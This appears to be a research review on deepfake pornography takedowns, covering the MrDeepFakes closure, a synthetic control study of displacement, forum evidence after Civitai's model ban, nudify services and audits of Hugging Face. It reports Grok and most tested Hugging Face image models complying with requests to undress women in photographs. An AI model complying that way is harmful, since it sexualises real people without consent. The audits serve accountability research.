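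MrDeepFakes had posted a shutdown notice on its home page by Sunday 4 May 2025, according to CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down after service provider pulls support*. In the notice, quoted in NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), the site blamed the permanent loss of "a critical service provider" and a loss of data. It said it would not relaunch and that any site claiming to be its successor was fake. The videos and the forum disappeared. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that nobody outside the site knew which provider had left, or why.

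On 28 April, a week before the closure, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. The supplier may have left because of the vote, but there is no direct evidence, and CBS News described the connection as unclear. Bellingcat (2025), a group of investigative journalists, offered another explanation. With Canadian and Danish news organisations, it had been investigating a man it identified as a major figure behind the site. It published his name on 7 May and noted that the site had closed soon after the journalists asked him for comment.

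Henry Ajder, a specialist in deepfakes, told CBS News that the site's users would scatter, probably to less mainstream services such as Telegram, and that no replacement would be as big or prominent. If Ajder was right, the closure displaced some activity but reduced the audience.

### How the synthetic control method works

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three sites that were already running before MrDeepFakes closed. They withheld the names of two, which they call Website A and Website B. The third is 4chan, where users post anonymously. Each site divides its pornography into subforums, including at least one where people share or request fakes of real people.

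Researchers use the synthetic control method to estimate what would have happened without an event. They combine several units that the event should not have affected, called donors, into an artificial unit that behaved like the affected, or "treated", unit before the event. Here the treated units are the subforums for fakes, and the donors are subforums on the same site for other kinds of pornography. The design is a quasi-experiment because it has a treated group and a comparison group, but the subforums were not randomly assigned to them.

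The data cover October 2024 to September 2025, with about 30 weeks before the House vote and 23 after it. For each treated subforum, the researchers choose a weight w for every donor. No weight can be negative, and together they must add up to 1. The best weights are those that make this sum as small as possible over the weeks before the event:

Σ (posts in the treated subforum − weighted average of posts in the donors)²

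In an invented example, a subforum for fakes had 100, 110 and 120 posts in the three weeks before the event. Donor X had 80, 90 and 100, and donor Y had 140, 150 and 160. Giving X a weight of two-thirds and Y a weight of one-third reproduces the subforum's counts exactly. In the week after the event, X had 105 posts and Y had 165, so the synthetic subforum had 125. If the actual subforum had 185, the estimated effect of the event would be the difference of 60 posts.

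The synthetic subforum never matches the real one perfectly, so a gap between them may be ordinary error. To judge the gap's size, the researchers average the squared weekly gaps before the event and after it, then divide the later average by the earlier one. If the gap was typically 10 posts before the event and 50 after it, the ratio is 2,500 / 100 = 25. A high ratio means that the two subforums diverged after the event.

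Even a high ratio could be common on a volatile site. The researchers therefore ran placebo tests, repeating the whole procedure with each donor in turn treated as the subforum for fakes. Nothing special should have happened to the donors at the end of April, so their ratios show how large a divergence ordinary fluctuation can produce. If the subforum for fakes has the highest ratio among the 27 units, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037, which is the probability that it would rank first by luck if every ranking were equally likely.

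The number of units limits how strong the evidence from such a test can be. After Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro excluded unsuitable boards and poorly fitting placebos, 4chan had only ten units, including the treated one. The best possible rank is 1 of 10, which a board would reach by chance one time in ten, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.10 however much posting rises. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 takes at least 20 units. The researchers still count the 4chan result as significant because it reached the lowest possible p-value.

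### More posts on all three sites

The table gives the average weekly gap over the 23 weeks after the House vote. A contributor counts as "newly active" if they post after a break of at least two months. 4chan has no figures for contributors because its users are anonymous.

| Site and subforum | Measure | Average weekly gap | Placebo rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
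| Website A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

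The increase on Website A is large. Its subforum for fakes received 75,297 posts in the year, or about 1,450 a week, so the gap is roughly half of an average week's posts. The gaps on 4chan's request board and in Website B's AI category are about a third and an eighth of an average week's posts, respectively.

Website A, which had the largest relative increase, appears to ignore removal requests, while Website B generally complies with them. This would fit with users moving to sites where they expect less enforcement. But three sites are too few to establish a pattern, and Website A may have grown faster for unrelated reasons.

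The placebo tests led Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro to report no significant change in "Celebrities" on Website B or in "Fakes". The ratio for "Celebrities" was 27.1, so the typical prediction error was about five times as large after the event as before. Taken alone, that would suggest a substantial fall, but seven of the other subforums diverged even more with no known cause.

The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request board and judged that 86.1% asked for synthetic intimate imagery. People posted photographs and asked others to undress the person shown or put her face into a sexual scene. Many described her as a girlfriend, wife, co-worker or classmate, and most of the targets seemed to be private individuals.

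The extra 3,294 posts a week are not all requests. The researchers sampled only opening posts, but the weekly count also includes replies, and some threads have dozens of them. The increase could mean more requests, more replies to each request, or more conversation. It is still relevant to misuse because many of the replies contain the finished images.

If the rankings were independent, the probability that the AI or request subforums on all three sites would rank first by chance would be 1/27 × 1/51 × 1/10, or about 1 in 14,000. Something beyond ordinary fluctuation almost certainly increased posting. But anything that affected these subforums and not the rest of each site would produce the same rankings, whether or not it was related to MrDeepFakes.

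### Whether the closure caused the rise

The House vote and the closure came a week apart, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat them as one compound event and acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of the two. The vote might have discouraged some people from posting while the closure sent others to new sites, and the study would measure only the combined effect. If the journalists' investigation led to the closure, the two events had different causes and happened to coincide.

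The timing on Website A is a more serious problem. Posting there began to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March, and the gap was clear by mid-April, when MrDeepFakes was still open. That part of the rise cannot have come from people who had lost access to MrDeepFakes.

In response, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran a backdated test. They moved the start of the event to 16 March, a compliance deadline for platforms under the UK's Online Safety Act, and refitted the weights using only the weeks before that date. The average gap was 762.7 posts a week, compared with 737.1 originally, and the gap in contributors was 102.7, compared with 111.2. They conclude that the increase is robust, although its exact start is uncertain, and suggest that users may have followed the progress of the new laws and moved early.

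The backdated test confirms that posting rose and that this result does not depend on the original starting date, but it weakens the case that the closure caused the rise. The new period is 29 weeks long and includes six weeks before the House vote. If the rise had started only after the vote, the gaps in those six weeks would have been near zero and pulled the average down to about 585 posts. Instead the average went up, which suggests that the gap was already large before the vote. The comparison is rough because the weights changed, but most of the evidence suggests that the increase began before MrDeepFakes closed. The closure may have prolonged or enlarged it.

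The divergence may have started early because users anticipated the laws. That explanation would be more convincing if the other sites showed the same pattern, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report no comparable early divergence on them. They attribute the difference to how much risk of enforcement users saw on each site. The early start could also reflect a change at Website A itself, such as a few prolific new uploaders or an influx from another site.

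The comparison on 4chan is complicated by an incident that took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April, with the House vote following three days after it returned. Posting on the request board and in its synthetic control then recovered until about 19 May. Because all the boards went through the outage, the comparison removes any effect that was the same for each, but not differences in how fast they recovered. People who want a picture made may have returned sooner than people who chat about drawings, or may have saved up requests during the outage.

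A backlog would not explain a gap that lasted for months. The researchers also note that the request board was below its synthetic control before the outage and rose above it afterwards. Still, most of 4chan's donors are a poor match for the board. Several are devoted to pornographic cartoons, and their users have little reason to follow the same trends as people who ask for fakes of a classmate.

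The growth of AI image-making affects the results on all three sites. The donors are mostly other kinds of pornography, so they account for changes that affect a whole site, such as a seasonal dip in visitors, but not for a boom in AI images. There is good evidence of such a boom. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading nudify sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025. One of them received over twice its monthly average for December 2024 to May 2025.

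The method offers some protection against mistaking steady growth for an effect of the closure. If AI posts had already been rising faster than everything else, no blend of donors would have matched them before the event, and the poor fit would have been visible. Growth unrelated to the closure could explain these results only if AI posting accelerated in the spring of 2025, perhaps because a tool became easier to use. That is entirely possible, and Website B's AI category is a reason to suspect it. Posts there were slightly below the synthetic control until mid-June, then rose sharply until mid-July. MrDeepFakes users looking for a new site would probably not have waited six weeks to post. But the number of newly active contributors rose immediately, as one would expect if some of them had just lost another site.

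The labels on Website B are another problem. Users choose the category themselves, with little guidance, so someone who became nervous about the law might have switched from "Celebrities" or "Fakes" to "AI-generated" for the same picture. Posts in "Celebrities" fell by 64.8 a week, about 63% of the size of the rise in "AI-generated", so relabelling could in principle account for much of that rise. We can't tell from these figures whether it did, because one post can carry several labels and the fall may be only noise. Some of the extra "AI-generated" posts may also depict people who don't exist, since the label doesn't imply that a picture shows a real person.

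Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge the problem with labels and regard Website A as the more reliable source. It has a dedicated subforum with explicit rules about what belongs there. However, the rise on Website A began too early.

The Take It Down Act and the closure may also have changed activity in the donor subforums. The Act also covers real intimate images published without consent, which several of Website B's donors, such as those for voyeur and homemade pictures, could contain. If the law made people post less in those subforums, the synthetic control would fall and the gap would widen even if no more deepfakes were posted. If former MrDeepFakes users also posted ordinary pornography in the donor subforums, they would have raised the synthetic control and narrowed the gap. The placebo tests give some idea of how much donors fluctuate, but they cannot correct for a shock that affects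 many donors at once.

### Displacement and the net effect

The study found no sign that the vote and the closure together suppressed the sharing of fakes on these three sites. Four of the seven series rose with p-values below 0.05, a fifth ranked first among the ten units on 4chan, and none fell significantly. The closure may still have frightened some users away from similar sites, but if so, other growth outweighed the effect.

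The evidence that people moved from MrDeepFakes is weaker. The new contributors on Website B and the extra posts on 4chan after the vote are consistent with such a move. But "newly active" contributors include regulars who resumed posting after two months of silence. Matching usernames or watermarks across the sites would be more direct evidence of where contributors came from. Some of the posts may also be old MrDeepFakes videos that users had saved and reposted, which would be displacement of the archive but not new production.

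Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro argue that activity grew overall as well as moving to other sites. They note that the three sites had more posting and contributor activity in one year than MrDeepFakes had in its seven-year lifetime. This comparison cannot establish a net increase. Han and colleagues' counts for MrDeepFakes stop in November 2023, so they miss the last year and a half of a fast-growing site. Most of the activity on the other three sites would probably have happened without the closure. The difference is also smaller than it sounds for Website B, whose "AI-generated" category received 43,981 posts in the year. MrDeepFakes had 42,986 videos and 43,350 forum posts when Han and colleagues recorded it.

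Estimating the net effect would require subtracting the activity that disappeared with MrDeepFakes, and the result depends heavily on how fast the site was growing before it closed. From its launch to late 2023, it gained a little under 300 videos and forum posts a week on average. If it was still gaining roughly 300 a week in April 2025, the extra 840 weekly posts on Websites A and B would more than replace them. If its rate had tripled to 900, the extra posts would not quite make up the loss. Adding 4chan would produce a net increase even then, but only if thousands of replies are counted as equal to finished videos. None of these units is really comparable, since a post on Website A may contain one picture or a link to fifty videos.

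The calculation also leaves out viewers. Videos on MrDeepFakes averaged about 35,000 views each, and counts of posts and contributors don't measure how many people see a fake on the other sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro argue that rising requests imply a growing audience, but a requested picture may be seen only by the person who asked for it. Posting could therefore have increased while total viewing fell, as Ajder's prediction would imply.

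A smaller audience would help most the well-known women whose fakes had millions of viewers. It would help less in the cases common on 4chan, where the requester often knows the woman in the picture and can show it to people she knows. If the closure moved users from making celebrity videos to requesting pictures of acquaintances, that would be malign displacement. The 86.1% figure doesn't show that this happened, because the sample covers the whole study period and the researchers give no separate share for the months before the closure.

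Some activity probably moved to places that the study did not cover. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes communities of deepfake makers as highly mobile, with members on Telegram and Discord as well as public forums. Many sellers on MrDeepFakes had already made it easy for customers to follow them. Han and colleagues found that about a quarter of the videos with a description included contact details or invited private messages. Sellers who already dealt with buyers on Telegram could keep selling to them after the site closed. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, a policy brief on fakes of European parliamentarians, says that production moved "into the shadows" after MrDeepFakes and other large sites closed. That is plausible, and if it is right, data from public forums would miss some of the displacement.

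Closing MrDeepFakes also differed from removing a model. The site was mainly a place to share videos, find sellers and learn, and Han and colleagues found that its sections for buying trained models were empty. When it closed, members lost a library of videos and a source of technical help, since 57% of the forum's threads were about tools for making deepfakes. But anyone who already knew how to make the videos could still make them and only needed somewhere else to post them.

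The study is therefore weak evidence about model bans, although one took place during the period it covers. Civitai removed its models of real people on 22 May, less than four weeks into the 23-week period after the vote. Posts in Website B's AI category rose sharply between mid-June and mid-July, so the ban did not cause an obvious drop there. People may have kept the models they had downloaded or used nudify services instead. Posting might also have risen more if Civitai had left the models up. A study of the ban would need to measure something that depends on the deleted models, such as new images of the people they depicted, and compare those people with others the site never had models of.

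More recent closures may allow a cleaner test of what happens when a sharing site disappears. *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026) reports that in September 2026 New York prosecutors seized the domain names of twelve sites with videos of more than 1,200 people. Researchers who had recorded posting and viewing on those sites beforehand could subtract the activity that ended there from any increase elsewhere. AI images of invented people would make a better comparison than ordinary pornography, because they would reflect the general growth of AI image-making.

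## What forum records show users doing after a removal

Reddit banned r/deepfakes, the forum that made face-swapped pornography widely known, on 7 February 2018, and MrDeepFakes opened eight days later. Forum members discuss what they have lost, where else to go and how to make things themselves, so researchers can learn more from their posts about how people respond to a removal than from a count of files. Someone who used to download other people's models or videos may find them on another site, learn to make them, pay for them, switch to a nudify service or give up. Forum records contain some evidence of all these responses except giving up, because people who give up stop posting.

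### From Reddit to MrDeepFakes

*Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) compared r/deepfakes with the MrDeepFakes forum. The study used about 5,200 threads and 20,900 replies from MrDeepFakes, dating from the forum's opening to August 2021, and an archive of r/deepfakes from the two months before Reddit banned it. The archive lacks the text of the last month's replies but records how many replies each thread received.

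Public discussion shrank a great deal. The MrDeepFakes forum averaged 724.5 posts a month from the start of 2020 to August 2021, about 9.5% of the number on r/deepfakes in its busiest month, January 2018. Based on the totals, it averaged about 500 a month before 2020, so the new forum took roughly two years to approach a tenth of the old one's peak.

The ban may not have prevented the other 90%. Deepfakes were a novelty in the news in January 2018, and interest might have faded anyway, or kept growing, since r/deepfakes was so new. Twitter, Discord and Pornhub removed deepfakes in the same period, so any effect came from several bans together. The comparison also omits the video site attached to the replacement forum, where Han and colleagues later found 1.5 billion views. Fewer people discussed deepfakes in public after the ban, but the replacement site eventually had a far larger audience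 than its forum posts suggest.

Paid work became more common. On r/deepfakes, Timmerman and colleagues found 14 direct offers to pay for a deepfake, or seven a month. In August 2021 alone, MrDeepFakes members started 70 threads in the forum's section for paid requests. Over the whole period, 453 of the forum's 742 request threads offered payment, and 98.5% of the 742 asked for sexual material. The threads show only the start of a deal, since a typical reply invited the buyer to continue by private message. The average paid request had 442.5 views but 1.8 replies.

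The ban may have encouraged this trade by sending buyers and sellers to a site that gave them their own section. But a market might also have developed on r/deepfakes by 2021 if Reddit had not closed it. The forum was two months old when it was closed, and about half of its threads were about getting the software to work.

Timmerman and colleagues argue that a blanket ban can strengthen the use it was meant to suppress. Technical help was the most common topic in both communities. When Reddit removed that help along with the pornography, people who wanted to learn the technique for film effects or other lawful work had to look elsewhere. Many members of MrDeepFakes saw it as the only forum that would last, and one predicted that a new chat group about deepfakes would be banned "even if it's SFW" (safe for work). Beginners therefore learned the technique on a site devoted mainly to sexual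 deepfakes.

The records support only part of this argument. Technical help and pornography were already side by side on Reddit. Reddit also had a subreddit for non-sexual deepfakes, and the researchers leave open why people preferred MrDeepFakes to it. About 78% of people who posted on the MrDeepFakes forum posted in only one topic area, so most of those who asked for help never posted in the market, although they may well have watched the videos.

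MrDeepFakes also drew newcomers through YouTube and GitHub, which Reddit did not control. Of 30 YouTube tutorials the researchers sampled, 17 linked to the GitHub pages of two face-swap tools, and one of those pages linked to MrDeepFakes eight times. Anyone who wanted to make a deepfake in 2021 was likely to come across the forum, even if they had never heard of r/deepfakes.

### After Civitai's ban on models of real people

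The earliest reactions to Civitai's ban in May 2025 come from a Telegram channel for AI-made sexual images of real people, which Maiberg was reading at the time. Several members urged the rest to download as many models as they could before Civitai removed them. Others complained that the models were already gone. "The removal of those models really affect me," wrote one member, whom Maiberg describes as a prolific creator.

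That complaint is some evidence that the ban worked at first. Even a prolific creator, who was probably more likely than most users to have saved copies or to know how to make replacements, had relied on the hub. But the complaint came from one person in one channel, within five days of the ban. Maiberg expected the effect to be short because the models' creators could upload them to other sites.

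*Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum ... Communities* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of the following months. It covers 282,154 comments from a 4chan thread devoted to making synthetic intimate imagery and sharing the tools for it, and 78,308 posts and comments from six subreddits about AI pornography, all from 9 June to 21 November 2025. Users restart the 4chan thread whenever it reaches the site's length limit.

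Two researchers labelled 400 of the 4chan comments by hand, recording the writer's role (such as sharing images, asking for them, teaching others or just chatting), what the comment did, and any tool or file it mentioned. The team then trained a classifier to label roles and actions in the remaining comments and used keyword lists to find the tools. They tested both methods on 200 other comments with the F1 score, which is 1 when a method misses no labels and adds no wrong ones. The keyword lists scored 0.92, and the classifier scored 0.85 for roles and 0.68 for actions. The counts of tools are therefore fairly reliable, but the counts of what people were doing are rougher.

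About 12% of the comments mentioned a tool or file. LoRAs were mentioned most often (13,834 times), followed by the larger models they modify (10,009). Comments asking for a celebrity outnumbered those asking for a private person by 6,098 to 190, whereas most targets on the 4chan request board that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro sampled seemed to be private individuals. The thread's users wanted the kind of model that Civitai had just removed, so an effect of the ban should be easier to see here than on most forums.

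Medeiros and colleagues do not report a fall in anything after the ban. They report a brief rise, of unstated size, in how often people mentioned tools and files in July and August 2025, and they interpret it as possible displacement from Civitai to 4chan.

The forum comments are weak evidence of displacement. They begin on 9 June, more than two weeks after the ban, so there is no earlier period to compare them with. The researchers' chart also appears to show monthly totals, and June has only 22 days of data to July's 31, so July's total would be 41% higher even at a constant daily rate. The short month can't explain why mentions fell again after August, but a newly released model, for example, might have given people something to discuss for a few weeks. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also found that AI posts on another site rose sharply between mid-June and mid-July, which could mean that something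 other than Civitai's ban was affecting several communities that summer.

Medeiros and colleagues also write that users turned to file-sharing services when Civitai removed its models. The thread contains more than twice as many mentions of file-sharing services (4,014) as of model hubs (1,730), but without comments from before the ban, it is impossible to tell whether this pattern was new. Model hubs remained in use. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and online abuse, collected posts between December 2025 and March 2026. It found 467 that referred to one model-hosting site, most of them on 4chan.

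The new Take It Down Act does not seem to have frightened many of the thread's users. Some asked whether it had led to any arrests, and others dismissed it because celebrity deepfakes were still appearing every day. But a few long-standing members said they now shared some images only in private groups, where they believed the law did not apply.

### Asking others and learning to make images

A person who has lost access to a ready-made model can ask someone else to make the image, but this seems to have rarely worked in the 4chan thread. Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests for an image and found that only 62 (0.4%) received one in a direct reply. They suggest that unmet requests lead people to learn the technique or use a commercial service.

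The true success rate is probably much higher than 0.4%. In the same data, 7,365 of the requests drew a response, and about 42% of all comments in the thread contain an image or video. At a similar rate, thousands of the responses would contain one. Many responses were no doubt only remarks, but it is more likely that the classifier missed most fulfilled requests than that almost none were fulfilled. Some users may also have posted the finished picture as a new comment without linking it to the request.

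The evidence that people learned from each other is better. Of the 391 people who posted in the thread under a name, 172 shared images, and 71 of those had first taken part in another role, usually by chatting. Before sharing their first image, 40 of the 71 (56.3%) had been in contact with a teacher, meaning someone who answered technical questions or shared tools and instructions. Teachers wrote only 1.3% of the comments. Medeiros and colleagues therefore suggest that acting against people who teach or supply tools might deter more newcomers than acting only against those who post images.

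The 56.3% would mean more with a comparison group. The other 219 named users never shared an image, and the researchers do not report how many of them had been in contact with a teacher. If a similar share had, contact with teachers may just be common among people who post a lot. Some of the 71 may not have been beginners. Someone who had made images for years but chatted in June before posting a picture in July would count as a newcomer. Named users also wrote only 4% of the comments, and people who choose a name on an anonymous site are probably more committed than the rest.

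The thread shows that users keep their skills after a removal. Three-quarters of the requests for tools and files were for things people need to make images on their own computers. After a hub deletes its models, people who know how to replace them can still explain how, which makes replacement easier for those willing to learn. This help matters less to people who want a picture immediately and will not spend an evening installing software.

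### Paying for a model

Civitai's bounties are paid requests, so they are a record of what people wanted others to make for them. When they began, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one for a private person with no significant online presence. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* covers 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025, and found that 323 were for the likeness of a real person and that 289 of those were for women.

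Civitai banned paid requests for real people in August 2024, nine months before it banned the models. The researchers had about ten months of data from before this ban and five from after it, which could have provided a small test of how a removal affects demand. They report that the requests persisted but do not give separate counts for the two periods, so the requests may have continued at the old rate or fallen to a handful.

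Civitai also marked these requests inconsistently. Some carried a notice that only non-sexual and non-commercial images of the person were allowed, and that the person could ask for the request to be removed. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the 299 requests that were not explicit but on only 58.3% of the 24 that were. The second figure is uncertain because only ten explicit requests lacked the notice. Still, the difference makes sense if the notice depended partly on requesters declaring that they wanted images of a real person, since those who wanted forbidden images had a reason not to declare it.

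People made nearly all of the site's "Celebrity" models without a public commission. The 323 requests equal less than 1% of the 34,439 such models that Hawkins and colleagues counted. The site had about 21 requests a month for real people, fewer than MrDeepFakes, which had 70 paid requests in August 2021. A fifth of the people who requested models or images of real people on the site posted 56% of those requests, and such persistent customers are the most likely to find a seller elsewhere.

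### Switching to a nudify service

For people without technical skills, the simplest alternative is a nudify service. Many offer the first few images free. A basic nudify tool only alters an existing picture, so its results differ somewhat from a LoRA's. But many people who downloaded models of real people probably only wanted a nude.

Technically able users on 4chan showed little interest in commercial nudify products, which account for only 284 of the 49,525 mentions of tools and files in the thread. Medeiros and colleagues note that the thread's teachers dislike them. In the six subreddits, by contrast, 3,683 posts and comments named at least one of 54 nudify apps. The image model that 4chan users mentioned most often for undressing people came up only 18 times there, compared with 1,049 times on 4chan. Any former Civitai users who switched to such apps had probably only ever downloaded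 models, and rarely wrote about it.

Such a switch might show up in web traffic. Indicator found that ten leading nudify sites had just over 10 million visits in October 2025, about 400,000 (4%) more than six months earlier. The period includes the closure of MrDeepFakes and Civitai's ban. The downloads that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai average about 570,000 a month. Even if every lost download had led to one visit to a nudify site, traffic would have risen by only about 6%. Many users may therefore have switched, or none.

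Customers seem to move between services. One site more than doubled its traffic over roughly the same period, gaining about a million visits a month. The ten sites together gained far less, so the others probably lost visitors.

Larger estimates of this market are difficult to compare over time. An earlier ISD study, Puglielli and Craanen's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (2025), covered 31 websites that together had 21 million visits a month, according to 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*. In its 2026 study, ISD found 181 sites, and the ten largest alone had 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. That is more than double the earlier figure, but the later list includes face-swap sites and general image editors that lack safeguards, and some of their visitors are not looking for sexual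 content.

ISD's data are more useful for showing how people reach these sites. The table covers visits to the ten largest from December 2025 to February 2026.

| How visitors arrived | Visits (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 84.5 | 52.5% |
| From a search engine | 40.3 | 25.0% |
| From a link on another website | 26.0 | 16.1% |
| From social media | 5.8 | 3.6% |
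| From display advertising | 4.4 | 2.7% |

YouTube sent the most visitors of any social platform, with 1.82 million, followed by X with 1.3 million and Reddit with 691,000. Discord sent only about 47,000. These figures understate the role of forums and chat groups to some extent, because a person who hears about a service on Reddit and later types in its address counts as a direct visitor, as do many people who open a link in a private message. Still, someone who loses a model can find an alternative through a search engine without using a forum.

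The clearest fall that Medeiros and colleagues report is in the promotion of one nudify app, which they call Application A. Until October 2025, people mentioned it more than any other app in the six subreddits. Like many competitors, it gave users credits for recruiting new customers through personal links. That October, the company changed its terms of service so that it could end its reward schemes and cancel credits. Mentions dropped sharply, and most later mentions were complaints about lost credits.

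The complaints make it fairly likely that the new terms caused the drop, and the researchers conclude that providers can disrupt this kind of promotion. This is encouraging because banning individual promoters would probably achieve little. The average promoter posted such links only 2.4 times, so there were few persistent accounts to ban, whereas cancelling the reward affected everyone working for it.

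This example has serious limits as evidence for takedowns. Nobody removed a model, a tool or a site, and the app continued to work. The researchers do not quantify the drop and have no comparison group. They measured mentions on Reddit, not customers or images. Some users moved to other apps, which was easy because 27% of the people who posted these links were already advertising more than one. In ISD's data, the ten largest sites got only 0.4% of their visits from Reddit, so ending all promotion there might hardly affect use.

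Restrictions on Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, are closer to a takedown because they removed an ability people were using. In late December 2025 many users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs the women had posted. The company that runs Grok limited access to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added safeguards against undressing on 14 January. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance between November and the end of March. Most were posted in roughly the two weeks before 11 January. The count fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, when Grok appeared to have stopped complying.

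Many people evidently stopped asking Grok once they no longer got a picture. Requests might have fallen without the restrictions, however, because they peaked at the same time as news coverage. The posts also don't show whether these people lost interest or took the same photographs to a nudify service.

### Users who leave no record

Most people who use these forums never post. Paid requests on MrDeepFakes had roughly 250 views for every reply. When Timmerman and colleagues advertised paid interviews on the forum, more than 250 people looked at the advertisement, two responded, and one gave an interview. Forum posts after a removal therefore reflect the opinions of a small and unusually committed minority.

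Forum records also miss activity in private groups. Long-standing members of the 4chan thread wrote 8% of its comments but a third of those that mentioned a particular encrypted messaging app. Some said they used the app to keep images too extreme for the public thread. If a removal drives such people into private groups, public posting will fall even if they are as active as before. A move between public places can also look like a fall in activity. On 21 November 2025 the 4chan thread moved to a different board on the same site, and the researchers' data stop on that day because their archive does not cover the new board. Anyone counting comments only on the old board would have concluded that the activity had ended.

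People who give up are the hardest to find in forum records. One of the few traces is an August 2018 comment by a MrDeepFakes member, who wrote that the community had lost many members after the bans by Reddit and other sites. The member could not have known how many had given up and how many had gone elsewhere.

Users who lose interest after a removal tend not to post about it, which makes displacement look more common in forum records than it is. Suppose a hub removes its models, and of the 1,000 people who used them, 900 lose interest and 100 look for copies. A researcher reading the forums will see mostly requests from the 100 and could conclude that displacement is widespread. Private groups create the opposite error because they hide some of the users who do find copies. Researchers can't tell from public posts which error is larger.

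Tracking individual accounts across sites would help show what users did after a removal. The archive of r/deepfakes contains about 1,500 account names and the MrDeepFakes data nearly 4,000, but Timmerman and colleagues report no attempt to match them. Matching names would mainly find people with a reason to keep the same one, such as sellers whose customers know them. It would hardly be possible on 4chan, where more than 95% of the comments are anonymous.

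## Audits of whether hosts enforce their rules

A model that depicts a real person may be on a hub because users moved it there after another site banned it, which is displacement, or because the hub never removed it, which is weak enforcement. A model that nobody has taken down is no evidence about the effect of takedowns, although people cite both cases as proof that takedowns don't work.

Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a July 2025 article from a news site about AI, describes models hosted on Hugging Face. Most seem to have come from the project that archived Civitai's deleted files, so Civitai's ban had displaced them. But one model, made for sexual images of a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, so its uploader must have posted it around the end of February, well before Civitai's ban in May.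 Hugging Face had left it up even though the company's own rules prohibited it.

Displacement can also be followed by weak enforcement. A file re-uploaded to Hugging Face after a takedown elsewhere has been displaced, but how long it stays up depends on how Hugging Face enforces its rules. Audits, in which outsiders look for prohibited material on a site or test its tools, mainly measure enforcement.

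### Testing the apps on Hugging Face

The most thorough audit so far comes from AI Forensics, a European nonprofit. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined Hugging Face's "Spaces", free apps that let visitors run a model in the browser without a graphics card or technical skill. In July 2026 the site had 1.5 million of these apps and 2.9 million models.

Visitors use an app on Hugging Face without downloading it, so if Hugging Face switches the app off, they can no longer make images with it there. The developer may be able to start the app again on another host.

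The audit began with the apps' code. On 25 June 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked apps for each of 14 generative tasks and kept those that produce images or video. This left nearly 500, according to a letter about the audit from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). They then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to search each app's source code for moderation, such as a check that blocks an explicit image before the user sees it. They found checks on the output in only 3% of the apps, or about 15, and none that screened the user's request or uploaded picture.

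Bouchaud and Semenzin warn that the language model may have misclassified some apps, and they don't report how often it did. Even if the language model had missed half of the checks, 94% of the apps would have none, so only a very large error would change the conclusion. A bigger limitation is that an app can have safeguards outside its own code. The model behind the app may refuse sexual requests, or the app may send requests to an outside company that filters them. The 3% therefore covers only apps whose developers visibly added a filter, and the share that would block a fake nude could be higher.

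To address this problem, Bouchaud and Semenzin ran a second test on the models behind the image-editing apps that Hugging Face ranked highest by default. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and the same plainly worded request to undress her, with no attempt to trick it. Seven of the nine models complied. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, points out that mainstream tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini refuse this kind of request.

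Press coverage and the committee's letter describe the result as seven of nine apps, but it concerns the models behind them. An app with its own filter might still have refused, though the code review suggests that few have one. Nine models are also too few to estimate the percentage for image editors in general. If they had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. But these models were behind the top-ranked apps, which visitors are most likely to try, so the result helps show how easy it was to make a fake nude on the site that summer.

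Most of these models are presumably general image editors that can also restore an old photograph or remove a background. Deleting them would end those uses too, but requiring the apps to check their output would not. If Hugging Face removed one app, its users could open the next one in the ranking, which probably works similarly. They would have to look elsewhere only if Hugging Face acted against all the capable apps at once.

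### What people asked the decoy apps to do

To find out how people use such apps, Bouchaud and Semenzin put decoy image editors on Hugging Face for a week. The decoys answered every request with only an error message and recorded what users submitted, but not their account names or internet addresses. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 submissions in 33 languages. Gemma 4, a Google model that can interpret pictures and text, sorted them into categories.

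The published percentages have different bases, so the table converts them into approximate numbers of submissions.

| Type of request | Published share | Approximate number | Share of all 1,081 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 | 73% |
| Undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 | 61% |
| The same, where the person is a woman | 95% of the row above | 622 | 58% |
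| Sexual request involving a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 | 4.9% |
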